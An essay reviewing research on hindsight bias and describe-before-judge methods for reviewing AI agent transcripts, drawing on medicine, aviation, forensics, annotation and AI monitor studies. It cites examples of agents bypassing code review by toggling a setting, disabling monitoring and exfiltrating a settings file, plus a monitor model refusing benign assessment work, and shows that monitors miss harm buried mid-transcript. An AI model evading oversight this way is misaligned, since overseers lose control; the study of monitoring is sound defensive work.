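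Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome is fair evidence against a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. A transcript usually contains most of what the agent had seen, so the outcome should seldom change a reviewer's view of what the agent knew. The outcome can be better evidence of motive, because the agent's visible reasoning may be incomplete. For example, if an agent's mistakes keep disabling the software that monitors it, bad luck is a poor explanation.

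### The same care, judged differently

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested whether expert reviewers are biased in this way. They took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. 112 practising anaesthetists, who didn't know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. Each saw only one version of any case, according to Cooper's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, which summarises a talk by Cheney.

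Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. A difference of about 30 points for identical care is large enough to obscure most of what a review is meant to measure.

Cheney also described a study in which pairs of reviewers examined the same malpractice claims. They agreed fairly well about permanent injuries but only slightly about temporary ones. The higher agreement about permanent injuries may have come partly from a shared tendency to condemn care that ended badly. If so, the bias would have raised agreement without making the reviewers more accurate.

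The anaesthetists always knew of some injury, so the study can't separate harshness after bad news from leniency after good news. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, added a group that learned no outcome. They asked 191 Dutch doctors, mostly in emergency medicine, to rate the care in four written cases. In three of the cases, the outcome made a clear difference to the share of doctors who called the care adequate:

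| Case | Quality of care the researchers intended | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Good | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma | Below average | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain | Poor | 5% | 8% | 24% |

When the care was good, the main effect was that doctors judged it more harshly after learning of a bad outcome. When the care was poor, nearly all the doctors who learned no outcome already condemned it, and the main effect was that doctors judged it more leniently after learning of a good outcome. The chest pain figures are rough, with only about 60 doctors for each version. But this leniency is the greater worry for transcripts, because subtle misbehaviour often comes with a finished task and a confident closing message.

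Plaum and colleagues measured hindsight bias separately by asking how likely a bad outcome had been. For the abdominal pain case, doctors who weren't told the outcome estimated 15% on average, and those told of a bad outcome estimated 32%. In the fourth case, where a patient with a headache received excellent care, learning the outcome changed neither the ratings nor the estimates. More experienced doctors were no less affected. *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, from St Emlyn's, summarises another study of doctors reviewing case notes, in which seniority also made no difference.

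The closest evidence on whether writing would have helped them comes from *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 62 supervisors of trainee doctors read six written cases in which the trainee settled on one diagnosis without considering another plausible one. Each supervisor read that the patient recovered in half of the cases, and that the trainee was wrong and the patient got worse in the other half. Supervisors scored the trainee from 1 to 10, wrote down good and bad points, and then scored the trainee again.

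The average score was 6.26 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, on a scale where 6 is a pass. Writing changed neither the scores nor the gap between them. The supervisors wrote about the right things, since 97% of their points concerned the trainee's reasoning rather than the result, but they listed 2.35 bad points per case after a bad outcome and 1.80 after a good one. Someone who read only these specific remarks about the trainee's conduct might not have guessed that the outcome had influenced how many there were.

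The supervisors knew the outcome when they started writing, and reviewers who describe a transcript with an alert on the screen are in the same position. This isn't a test of describing before judging, though, because the supervisors had already given a score and wrote feedback rather than a neutral account.

The result also suggests a drawback to hiding outcomes. The trainees made the same mistake in both versions, so some of the extra criticism after a bad outcome was probably deserved. The bad outcome may have prompted supervisors to look harder and notice a real fault. If so, hiding it would remove a useful clue along with the bias.

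### How aviation separates facts from analysis

Accident investigators can't hide the outcome from themselves, since they begin with the wreckage. What they do instead is keep the facts apart from the conclusions on paper. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets the standards that countries follow when they investigate air accidents. A final report under Annex 13 has four main parts, which IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a glance*, a guide from the international federation of airline pilots' associations, lists in order:

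1. Factual information, including the history of the flight, injuries, weather and flight recorders.
2. Analysis of that information.
3. Conclusions, meaning the findings and the causes or contributing factors.
4. Safety recommendations.

According to *Investigation*, an online guide to the final report, investigators should analyse only what the factual part documents, so they can't introduce a new fact to support a conclusion. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency responsible for these standards, says in its *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020) that the facts should include conflicting evidence. When specialist groups handle parts of a large investigation, each group must report all the relevant facts, "whether or not considered significant to the findings".

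ICAO's rule would improve most descriptions of transcripts. A transcript reviewer who has concluded that an agent bypassed code review tends to leave out the message in which the user said the code reviewer was on holiday. Under the rule, the transcript reviewer has to keep that message in the description and explain in the analysis why it doesn't excuse the agent.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also divides the work between people. *NTSB Post Accident Guidance* (2024) explains that airlines, manufacturers and others with technical knowledge help to establish the facts, but only the NTSB analyses them and determines the probable cause. Its five board members vote on that cause. A manufacturer knows its own engines better than anyone but has a strong interest in what the report concludes, so the NTSB uses its knowledge without letting the manufacturer decide the cause.

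The NTSB publishes much of the factual record separately, in a file called the public docket. Under *Records from accident investigations* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, the docket contains the investigators' factual reports and other pertinent documents. It also holds findings that the outside parties propose, under the same code's rule on the *Public docket*, so it isn't purely factual. In the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual* (2002), written for major accidents, the docket comes before the technical review, the parties' submissions and the drafting of the final report. The parties therefore know which facts they are arguing about before the board reaches a conclusion, and outsiders can later check the conclusion against the same facts.

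All this makes a report easier to challenge, but nobody seems to have tested whether it makes the findings more accurate. A test would be difficult with real accidents, since few get two independent official investigations and there is no known correct answer to check the findings against. Researchers could instead give the same invented evidence to two groups of investigators and ask only one group to complete a factual report before starting the analysis.

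The separation also does little against hindsight. Everyone who writes the factual part knows that the aircraft crashed, and often roughly why, so they can word the chapter neutrally and still fill it with whatever seems relevant given the outcome. Under ICAO's guidance, the chair of each specialist group drafts both that group's facts and its analysis, and the order of the chapters doesn't guarantee that the investigators thought in that order. Henriksen and Kaplan warn in *Hindsight bias, outcome knowledge and adaptive learning* that investigations of medical error may miss important parts of the story when they are anchored to a known outcome.

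### Investigators find what they look for

Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel made a more general objection in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009). They studied eight manuals for accident investigators and argued that every manual relies on an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen. Investigators use the model to decide which factors to examine, so the causes they report reflect the model as well as the accident. An investigator who assumes that accidents result from a chain of failures will look for failures. If the accident came from ordinary actions that combined badly, the relevant facts may never get into the factual part of the report.

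ICAO's demand for "all the relevant facts" doesn't solve this problem, because what counts as relevant depends on the model. A form for describing transcripts has the same weakness. If its designers think of misbehaviour as a single forbidden act, they will include questions about deletions, payments and outside recipients, but not about whether the agent changed a setting and later changed it back, which is how the agent that Transluce studied avoided code review.

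Separating the facts from the analysis can't remove the model's influence, but it makes that influence easier to see and correct. Unlike a bare verdict, a separate record of the facts lets a reader look at the headings and notice that nobody asked about restored settings. It also lets someone with a different theory reanalyse the recorded facts and at least know which ones are missing.

This reply works better for transcripts than for aircraft. Investigators who didn't photograph a valve before the wreckage was scrapped can't do so later. A company that has kept the transcript can describe it again with a better form, if it is willing to pay for the hours. The objection is still serious when the judge sees only the description, or when nobody revises the form after it misses something.

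### Recording the trace before seeing the suspect

Forensic scientists can reduce their version of this problem because a laboratory can control what an examiner knows. An examiner compares a trace from a crime scene, such as a smudged fingerprint, with a sample from a suspect. The trace is often unclear, and if the examiner has the suspect's print alongside it, a faint mark may start to look like a ridge in the suspect's finger.

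This seems to have happened in 2004, when the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The US Justice Department's inspector general later concluded that the examiners had found some real similarities and then, influenced by Mayfield's prints, begun to see further features in the Madrid print that weren't there.

To limit bias in DNA analysis, Krane and colleagues proposed in *Sequential unmasking* (2008) that the analyst interpret the DNA from the crime scene and record the result before seeing the suspect's profile or other reference samples. The analyst then makes the comparison. *Context Management Toolbox* (2015), by Dror and colleagues, extends this to other kinds of comparison. Examiners may still revise their first account after seeing the suspect's sample, but the procedure restricts the changes and requires a record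 of them. The laboratory holds back each piece of information until the work it could bias is finished, then releases it in time for the work that needs it.

There is reasonable evidence that context changes examiners' conclusions. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to be a match years earlier, and told them it was the FBI's mistaken match from Madrid. Four of the five changed their conclusion. The sample is very small, and examiners sometimes contradict themselves even without a misleading story. Dror and Hampikian (2011) sent a DNA mixture from a real rape case to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. The original analysts, who did know about it, had concluded that a suspect could not be excluded. Only one of the 17 agreed, while 12 excluded the suspect and four found the evidence inconclusive. The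 original analysts may have differed from the 17 in other ways, so context isn't the only possible explanation.

Evidence on what examiners see is more useful here because it concerns the description itself. Ulery and colleagues (2015) had 170 fingerprint examiners mark the features of a trace, then showed them a comparison print and let them revise their marks. When examiners declared a match, they had added or removed features about 90% of the time. Many of these changes may have been improvements, since a clear print can help someone interpret a blurred one. But in the study's one wrong match, the examiner added almost all of the matching features after seeing the comparison print.

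Far fewer studies directly test the remedy than test the bias. In Ulery and colleagues' study, every examiner marked the trace first, so there was no comparison group to show whether this rule prevented errors. Examiners still changed their minds, but the rule left a record of the changes. A supervisor who saw that nearly every matching feature was added late would have had good reason to order a second examination. On this evidence, the log of changes is at least as valuable as the order of the work.

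### Hiding the alarm until the description is finished

In transcript review, the equivalent of the suspect's sample is any information from outside the record that suggests a verdict, such as a monitor's score, the text of an alert, a complaint or news of later damage. A reviewer can fully follow the describe-before-judge rule with all of these on the screen. Locking the description before the reviewer learns of them is a separate safeguard.

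| Procedure | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer writes first, with the alert visible | A verdict with no account of the facts | The reviewer picks facts that fit the alert |
| The reviewer writes first, with the alert hidden, but can edit later | The alert influencing the first draft | The reviewer rewrites the draft to fit the alert, and nobody can tell |
| The reviewer writes with the alert hidden, and the software then locks the text | The alert influencing the first draft, and unrecorded rewriting | The reviewer's own first impression slants the account |

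In the supplier example, suppose the company later learns that a competitor has its prices. A reviewer who knows this will look for outside recipients and will almost certainly record the copy to Voss. The description will look careful, but it is weak evidence that the reviewer would have noticed Voss when nobody had complained, which is when most subtle misbehaviour has to be caught.

Reviewers who receive only flagged transcripts know that each one looked suspicious, even if the screen doesn't show the alert. To hide it, the organisation would have to mix in transcripts that the monitor passed. Dubois and colleagues recommend checking a sample of those anyway, so some of the extra reading would serve both purposes. The transcript itself also contains outcomes, such as a failed test or the agent's claim of success. Software could show the transcript in sections and save the reviewer's description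 of each before revealing the next, although reviewers would then need to go back later to connect steps that are far apart.

Telling reviewers to disregard the alert would be easier, but Fischhoff's students couldn't disregard an outcome when he asked them to. Van Sassen and colleagues also consider warnings ineffective.

The main drawback of withholding the alert is that the reviewer loses a guide to where to look. In a transcript of several hundred messages, a reviewer without that help may describe the decisive command in half a line or miss it. The experiments in which students diagnosed ECGs better when they started with a possible diagnosis also suggest that such a guide helps. This is a reason to show the alert after the software has locked the description, rather than never. The reviewer can then return to the passage the alert concerns and add what is missing, with the time of each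 addition recorded. The verdict then draws on all the evidence, including outcomes that are fair evidence about motive.

The dated additions would also help an organisation find out what its reviewers contribute. If the decisive fact is usually in the locked description, the reviewers are finding misbehaviour on their own. If it is usually added only after they have read the alert, the organisation depends on the monitor to detect misbehaviour, and its reviewers will probably miss whatever the monitor misses.

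## Facts, verdicts and written reasons in annotation and rating

Companies that develop AI systems pay large numbers of people to label pictures and texts. The items are short and labellers are easy to find, so researchers can give several groups the same items with different instructions and compare the answers. They can rarely do this with hospital records or air accidents. Some of these experiments separate questions of fact from questions about rules, and others require a written reason with every label.

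### Recording facts without knowing the rule

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether verdicts computed from factual answers match the verdicts people give directly. They recruited 3,373 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They wrote four rules, and an item broke a rule if it had any one of three features.

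| Rule | Items | Features that break the rule | Extra violations when computed from facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dress code | Photos of outfits | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 points |
| School meals | Photos of food | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15–20 points |
| Dogs in apartments | Photos of dogs | Large; badly groomed; aggressive appearance | 15–20 points |
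| Online forum | Comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

Each set had 2,000 items, and 20 people in each group labelled every item. The first group said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers then computed the verdict, counting a single "yes" as a violation. The second group read the rule, said whether the item broke it and then marked the features that justified their answer.

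The factual answers produced more violations in all four sets, though logically both methods should give the same result. The last column of the table shows the average gap in the share of people whose answers amounted to a violation. Part of the gap arose in the factual answers themselves, because the first group reported 11 of the 12 features more often than the second did. For example, people were more likely to call a dog large when they weren't deciding whether it could live in the building.

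The gap remained when Balagopalan and colleagues told a third group the setting but not the rule. They were checking whether the first group's labels differed only because that group didn't know what the labels were for, since an outfit that is modest at a party may be revealing in an office. For the meals and the dogs, knowing the setting made no significant difference to the factual labels.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give an item the benefit of the doubt when they have to say that it broke a rule. A wrong accusation could hurt someone, while a factual mistake only misdescribes the world. Ghassemi, the study's senior author, says in MIT IMES's news article *Study* that people would label features differently if they knew that a judgement depended on them. The third group complicates this explanation, because its members knew that the features would help someone evaluate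 the outfit or meal. People may become more cautious only when they are given an explicit rule or are responsible for the verdict.

### More violations, but not better detection

There was no answer key, so this result does not by itself support policy-blind descriptions, even though facts recorded without the rule yielded more violations. Nobody can say, for example, how short a skirt has to be before it is really short. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the second group's direct verdicts as the target, so they count the extra violations as false alarms. By that standard, AI models that they trained on the factual labels also wrongly reported violations more often.

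The pattern looks more like a lower threshold than better discrimination. The two groups differed most over contested items. They gave significantly different verdicts on 38% of all the meals, and on up to 63% of the meals whose factual labels had already split the first group. The labellers could also see the whole photo or comment, so there was little for them to overlook. The experiment therefore can't show whether recording facts helps someone notice a copied address in a long transcript.

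Computing verdicts from a form is risky when any "yes" counts as a violation, because mistakes add up. Suppose a reviewer wrongly answers "yes" to a question 5% of the time, and the mistakes are independent. With three questions, about 14% of harmless items get at least one wrong "yes". With 20 questions and an error rate of 2%, the share is about 33%. An organisation that uses a detailed form should therefore let someone examine the facts behind a "yes" before treating it as misbehaviour.

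The wording of the questions probably matters too. Reviewers can give the benefit of the doubt when judging whether something was "large" or "aggressive", but not when counting the people who received an email. Questions about names, amounts and step numbers should produce less of this gap than a question about whether a change was "significant".

### When the facts come first

The second group in this study judged first and then recorded facts. As a check, Balagopalan and colleagues also had people mark the facts first for part of the data. The violation verdicts didn't differ significantly between the two orders.

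This is a direct test of order, and it counts against the idea that describing first is enough to change a verdict. But the task was far easier than reading a transcript. People answered three yes-or-no questions about one picture or comment, and they knew the rule throughout. In the main experiment, the verdict and the facts were also on the same screen. A transcript reviewer may form an opinion at step 5 and read another 300 steps with it in mind, so an early verdict has much more opportunity to distort the review. The check also compared how often people reported violations, not their accuracy.

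Evidence from courtrooms suggests that order can matter in longer tasks, though describing first may not always help. Balagopalan and colleagues cite a jury study by Simon and Mahan in which jurors were less likely to find the defendant guilty if they first estimated how likely it was that the defendant had committed the act. If transcript reviewers reacted the same way, describing first would make them more lenient, and they might miss more harm. Balagopalan and colleagues also cite work by Holyoak and colleagues, which found that people's views of mixed evidence shift to support the verdict they are moving towards. That is a reason for reviewers to record the facts early, before the verdict can affect what they record.

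Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which order is correct. They point out that US Supreme Court justices vote on a case before one of them writes the reasons. But the court doesn't decide the facts, whereas a transcript reviewer has to find them before judging.

### Asking for a passage with each label

Other researchers have kept the direct verdict but asked people to support it. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) had Mechanical Turk workers judge whether 700 web pages were relevant to a search. Some workers only rated the page, while others also pasted in two or three sentences from it to support their rating. Five workers judged each page in each version of the task, and the researchers compared the answers with trusted judgements from TREC, an American programme for evaluating search systems.

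| Measure | Rating only | Rating and passage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time per page, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

The accuracy figures don't depend on what the workers pasted in, so the gain came from having to supply a passage at all. Fifteen points is a large gain for two seconds of work, but there are several reasons to doubt that an AI company would get the same result.

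The workers who only rated pages were right 65% of the time, not much better than the roughly 54% they would have scored by calling every page relevant. McDonnell and colleagues had deliberately let anyone take part, without test questions or other screening. Finding a plausible passage takes about as much work as doing the task honestly, so requiring one may have helped mainly by discouraging people from clicking at random. A company's own reviewers are presumably less careless to begin with.

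A smaller experiment fits this explanation. For *ER-Test* (2022), a study of how human explanations can help to train language models, crowd workers labelled 200 examples with or without marking the words that explained the label. After the researchers removed workers who had made little effort, agreement (kappa) was no higher with explanations (0.70) than without them (0.74). Explanations may still have improved accuracy, which the comparison didn't measure.

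The finding that marking passages adds little time is also less certain than the table suggests. The two-second difference applies only to workers who completed at least 20 tasks. They made up 8% of the workers but did about half the work, and even they were slower at first when they had to find passages. In an earlier study that McDonnell and colleagues cite, two trusted annotators typically took twice as long when they also had to mark their reasons. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), which analyses the same experiment in more detail, describes a possible problem with pay. Both versions paid five cents a page, so workers who expected the version with passages to take longer may have avoided it, abandoned it or rushed. Different kinds of workers may therefore have completed each version.

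McDonnell and colleagues don't report testing whether the passage should come before or after the rating. Some annotation projects have people mark the evidence before they choose a label. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024), three annotators read a claim and five pieces of evidence, marked the important words, chose a label and then briefly explained their choice. All three worked in that order, so there was no other order to compare it with.

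Requiring reviewers to quote a passage also does little to check a verdict of "safe", because no quotation can rule out a bad command elsewhere in the transcript. McDonnell and colleagues had a mild version of this problem when workers, in roughly 10% of cases, found no text that supported their judgement and typed a fixed phrase instead.

### Letting someone else check the reason

Passages were more useful when another worker read them. In a third version of the web page task, a second worker saw the page, the first worker's rating and the passage, and could confirm or change the rating. Accuracy with one reviewer was 85%. When McDonnell and colleagues combined the first judgement with those of four reviewers, accuracy rose to 96%, compared with 92% for five people who each supplied their own passage.

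In one of their examples, a worker rated a page about rescue dogs "definitely not relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, but pasted in a passage inviting readers to give the dogs a new home. The reviewer guessed that the rating was a slip and corrected it. With only the label, the reviewer would have had to judge the page from scratch.

Kutlu and colleagues also summarise two studies with less encouraging results. In an image-labelling study by Chang and colleagues (2017), asking for free-text justifications didn't raise accuracy by itself. Drapeau and colleagues (2016) had workers justify their answer, read an argument for the opposite answer and then reconsider. That generally improved accuracy, but on a fixed budget, buying more labels worked better. An organisation considering describe-before-judge has a similar choice, because the hours one reviewer spends writing could instead be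 used to have a second person read the transcript.

Adding more readers won't always be the better choice, though. If everyone who skims a transcript tends to skip the same line in a tool call, a second skim may add little. A passage or a form is more likely to help if it directs the second reader to something the first didn't look at.

### Rating people at work

Employers' assessment centres already teach assessors to observe, record and classify behaviour before they evaluate it. Lievens (2001) compared this approach with an alternative in *Assessor training strategies and their effects on accuracy, interrater reliability, and discriminant validity*. He randomly assigned psychology students and managers to one of three kinds of training, then had them rate candidates in an assessment exercise.

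One group learned to keep the four steps apart. Another learned a shared standard for which behaviour counts as good or poor on each quality. Both groups did better than a group given control training, but the people with the shared standard rated most accurately and agreed with one another most. This supports training assessors to observe and record. It also suggests that an organisation with time for only one kind of training should teach reviewers what misbehaviour looks like, which fits the experiments in which students read ECGs better when they started with a possible diagnosis.

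DeNisi, Robbins and Cafferty (1989) studied a written record more directly in *Organization of information used for performance appraisals*. In their experiments, people kept diaries of workers' behaviour before rating the workers. Grouping the notes by worker helped raters recall what each person had done and rate them accurately.

The help with recall matters less for transcripts, because reviewers can reread them, but the point about organisation may still apply. If an agent switches off a review requirement and switches it back on much later, a chronological list puts the two changes far apart. Grouping entries by the thing affected, such as a setting, file or recipient, puts both changes under the same heading. Researchers could easily test this by giving reviewers the same facts in either arrangement.

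### How researchers label agent transcripts

By 2026, some studies of AI agents were already separating facts from verdicts, mostly to check the work of AI judges. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, tested whether agents repair mistakes made earlier in a task, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line. An AI judge read the conversations in which the mistake had been corrected. To check the judge, two of the researchers independently read ten conversations and answered six questions about each:

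1. Were the wrong values correct by the end?
2. Did the agent tell the user what the error was before correcting it?
3. Did the user explicitly agree to the correction after the agent described it?
4. Did the agent achieve what the user wanted, say in its last message that work remained, or neither?
5. Did the agent's statements about its actions and prices match the tool results?
6. Did the agent make any other change without the user's explicit agreement?

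These questions are mostly factual, and none asks whether the agent behaved acceptably overall. A fixed set of rules turns the answers and some automatic checks into an outcome. This makes it possible to apply different rules without rereading the conversations, which would be necessary if reviewers had recorded only "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Of 279 conversations that the AI judge reviewed, 157 counted as complete recoveries under the main rules, which require the agent to tell the user about the error at some point. The number fell to 93 under stricter rules that required the agent to explain the error and get agreement before correcting it, and to 80 when the agent also needed explicit consent for its other changes.

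The two researchers agreed with each other, and with the AI judge, on all 60 answers. They agreed far more than the medical reviewers did on cause or preventability, probably in large part because the questions were concrete. But the material identified the error, so the researchers didn't have to find it. The AI judge had received only corrected conversations, so the answer to the first question should have been "yes" every time. Both researchers were also on the team that designed the study, and they had calibrated the instructions on other cases beforehand.

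Ten cases are also very few. Dokme and colleagues acknowledge that answers about the same conversation aren't independent, so it is safer to treat the sample as ten conversations than as 60 answers. Two reviewers who disagreed about something in a quarter of all conversations would still have about a 6% chance of agreeing on everything in a sample of ten.

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had people label many more transcripts, from agents that save procedures from past tasks and reuse them. In one example, a user gets an agent to write a script that sends private settings files to a team's server, and to save it as the standard procedure. When a later request is only for the standard scripts, the agent writes one that sends the settings file to an outside address. The later request contains nothing harmful, so a reviewer has to notice what the script does.

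Three annotators labelled 450 transcripts, 150 each from malicious tasks, harmless tasks in the same series and harmless tasks in a new session. They decided whether the agent had done something harmful and whether it had completed the legitimate work. They couldn't see the AI judges' labels or which method the agent had used to learn. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.78% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but works with any number of raters, was 0.87.

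Hiding the machine labels was a good precaution because it kept the annotators from simply agreeing with them. Mao and colleagues could then compare the AI judges with the majority of the three annotators. Their figures imply that the majority called 180 of the 450 transcripts harmful.

| AI judge | Harmful transcripts missed (of 180) | Harmless transcripts flagged (of 270) | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
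|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 18 | 12 | 90% | 4% |
| Grok-4.5 | 12 | 17 | 93% | 6% |

Grok-4.5 missed fewer harmful transcripts, but d′ is about 3.0 for both models, so the difference is almost entirely one of threshold.

### Shared misses look like agreement

Like kappa, alpha measures consistency rather than accuracy, so we can't tell from a value of 0.87 how many subtle harms the annotators caught. Suppose 100 transcripts include 40 with obvious harm, 5 with subtle harm and 55 with none. Three annotators all flag the 40 obvious cases and pass everything else. Their alpha is a perfect 1 and their hit rate is 89%, but they miss every subtle case.

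The mix of transcripts also makes high agreement easier to reach. About 40% of Mao and colleagues' sample was harmful, and it deliberately included clear cases of both kinds as well as borderline ones. They report one agreement figure for the whole sample, so agreement could be lower on the new-session tasks, where the request contains no sign of harm. In ordinary use, where perhaps 2% of transcripts are harmful, two annotators who each flagged 2% at random would agree about 96% of the time, so 94% agreement would be worse than chance.

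High agreement also leaves little room for improvement. Mao and colleagues don't report asking annotators for a written account before the labels, and the annotators still agreed. A study that used agreement to measure the benefit of describing first might find none, even if the descriptions helped every reviewer notice harm they had all been missing. Agreement could even fall if only one of three annotators started to catch subtle cases that all three had missed.

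Using the majority as the answer key causes a similar problem. If two of the three annotators overlook a harmful step, the transcript is labeled harmless, and an AI judge that flags it is scored as raising a false alarm. Gemini-3-Flash flagged 12 transcripts labeled harmless and Grok-4.5 flagged 17, and some of these may be such cases. To find out, someone would need to list what the agent did at the disputed steps and then ask the annotators whether they still think the transcript is harmless.

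## AI monitors that write a record before they judge

AI monitors are easier to experiment on than human annotators. A model keeps no memory between attempts, so researchers can give it the same transcript repeatedly and change only what it writes before the verdict. The most direct tests of describing before judging therefore use models as reviewers.

### Long transcripts make monitors worse

Long transcripts are a problem for AI monitors as well as for people. *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which monitors became less accurate as more harmless activity surrounded a dangerous action. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when the actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. Coding agents often produce transcripts of more than 500,000 tokens.

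Harmful actions in the middle of a transcript were the hardest to catch. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the harmful part and 100,000 after it, a monitor that answered without reasoning caught 5% of cases. Opus 4.6 did much better when it could reason before answering. Reminding monitors after every tool call to look for harmful actions helped them catch obvious ones, but not subtle ones with 300,000 harmless tokens on either side. These monitors answered only yes or no, and the experimenters kept the false alarm rate below 2% but didn't measure it exactly. Some of the extra misses may therefore have come from a higher threshold for answering yes, rather than a poorer ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

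Monitors can also become too suspicious. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied runs in which an agent reads a user's emails, works out what she owes her friends and pays them. They lengthened the runs with extra searches and paired each harmful run, such as one with a payment to the wrong person, with a harmless run that was otherwise identical. Claude monitors scored each run from 1 to 5. When runs exceeded 30,000 tokens, the monitors gave the harmless ones higher average scores than the harmful ones.

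Yang and colleagues tried a two-stage remedy. One model reads the whole transcript and writes a ledger, and another scores the ledger without seeing the transcript. Without ledgers, harmful runs of more than 50,000 tokens scored about the same on average as harmless ones. With ledgers, they averaged more than 1.5 points higher than harmless ones for most kinds of violation.

Most of these ledgers weren't neutral descriptions, so the result doesn't clearly show that describing before judging helps. The writers had separate instructions for each kind of violation, such as checking the payee against the user's request, while the ordinary monitors had only general advice about suspicious behaviour. Much of the gain may have come from knowing what to look for. Three of the four ledger formats also ended with "PASS" or "FAIL". Under its scoring guide, the second model had to give a 1 after a "PASS"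 and a 4 or 5 after a "FAIL", so it had little left to judge.

Only the ledger for repeated payments had no verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 had refused to assess any of these runs up to 40,000 tokens, apparently because it mistook the request for one to help with money laundering. The ledger's neutral wording stopped these refusals, which aren't a problem with human reviewers. But the second model sometimes gave harmful runs low scores because a plain list of payments didn't show what was wrong with them. A human judge given a neutral description could make the same mistake if nobody has explained which patterns matter.

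### Ledgers from a writer who hasn't seen the rule

Nagarajan and colleagues ran a much cleaner test, in which the writer did not see the policy and the judge saw only the ledger. They used 900 transcripts, 300 from each of three collections. In the first collection, agents did office tasks, and in half the runs they also completed a hidden harmful task. The second came from customer service for an airline and a shop, and the third from a telecom company's support line.

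Nagarajan and colleagues then wrote rules for these transcripts and never showed them to the writer. Some rules forbade a single action, such as deleting a file, and named the tools involved. Others forbade the same actions in plain words, without naming tools. A third kind depended on several facts, such as whether the user had mentioned the person the agent emailed. A script used the tool results to determine whether each transcript broke each rule, so the researchers had correct answers to check against, which medical reviewers usually lack.

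Gemma-4-12B, a small model by current standards, both wrote the ledgers and judged from them. For comparison, it also judged from the full transcripts, as did the larger Gemma-4-31B. The table gives the AUC for the narrative ledgers, averaged over the rules in each set.

| Transcripts | Rules | Small model, full transcript | Small model, ledger | Ledger significantly better? | Larger model, full transcript |
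|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Single action | 0.881 | 0.882 | No | 0.923 |
| Office | Plain wording | 0.836 | 0.891 | No | 0.898 |
| Office | Several facts | 0.706 | 0.777 | Yes | 0.713 |
| Airline and shop | Single action | 0.830 | 0.938 | Yes | 0.929 |
| Airline and shop | Plain wording | 0.769 | 0.920 | Yes | 0.829 |
| Airline and shop | Several facts | 0.823 | 0.825 | No | 0.905 |
| Telecom | Single action | 0.971 | 0.979 | No | 0.992 |
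| Telecom | Plain wording | 0.816 | 0.966 | Yes | 0.969 |

The small model did significantly better with ledgers on four of the eight sets, and there was no significant difference on the other four.

The two largest gains came with plainly worded rules. When the tool's name was removed from a rule, the small model got worse at judging from the full transcript, while its accuracy with ledgers changed by less than 0.02. A ledger is also written in plain words, so it is easier to match with such a rule. A human reviewer who knows the software would seldom need this help, since they can see that a command called "refuel_data" adds mobile data.

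The gain on office rules that combine several facts is more relevant to human reviewers. Most of it came from the rule against emailing anyone the user hasn't mentioned, which the email to Voss broke in the supplier example. The AUC for this rule was 0.840 with ledgers and 0.591 with full transcripts, which fits the idea that a description brings distant details closer together. The ledger made little difference on the other three rules in the set.

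The small model's yes-or-no answers also show why counting only the violations caught is misleading. Of the 93 transcripts that broke the email rule, it missed 20 when it read ledgers and 6 when it read full transcripts. But with full transcripts, it flagged 198 of the 207 that didn't break the rule. To compare the readers fairly, Nagarajan and colleagues set thresholds on half of the transcripts, aiming for at most 10% false alarms, and tested them on the other half. Across all four rules, the small model caught 60% of violations with ledgers and 6% with full transcripts. The larger model caught 45% with full transcripts.

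Nagarajan and colleagues also checked whether the small model was applying the rules or just reacting to suspicious transcripts. They made small edits to rules, such as moving a spending limit from one cent above a purchase to one cent below it. When the edit reversed the correct verdict, the small model got both versions right in 88% of cases with ledgers and 60% with full transcripts. When the edit should have made no difference, it got both right in 74% of cases with ledgers and 86% with full transcripts. A reader with a ledger may respond more to the rule, including to changes that shouldn't affect the verdict.

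### What a good ledger keeps

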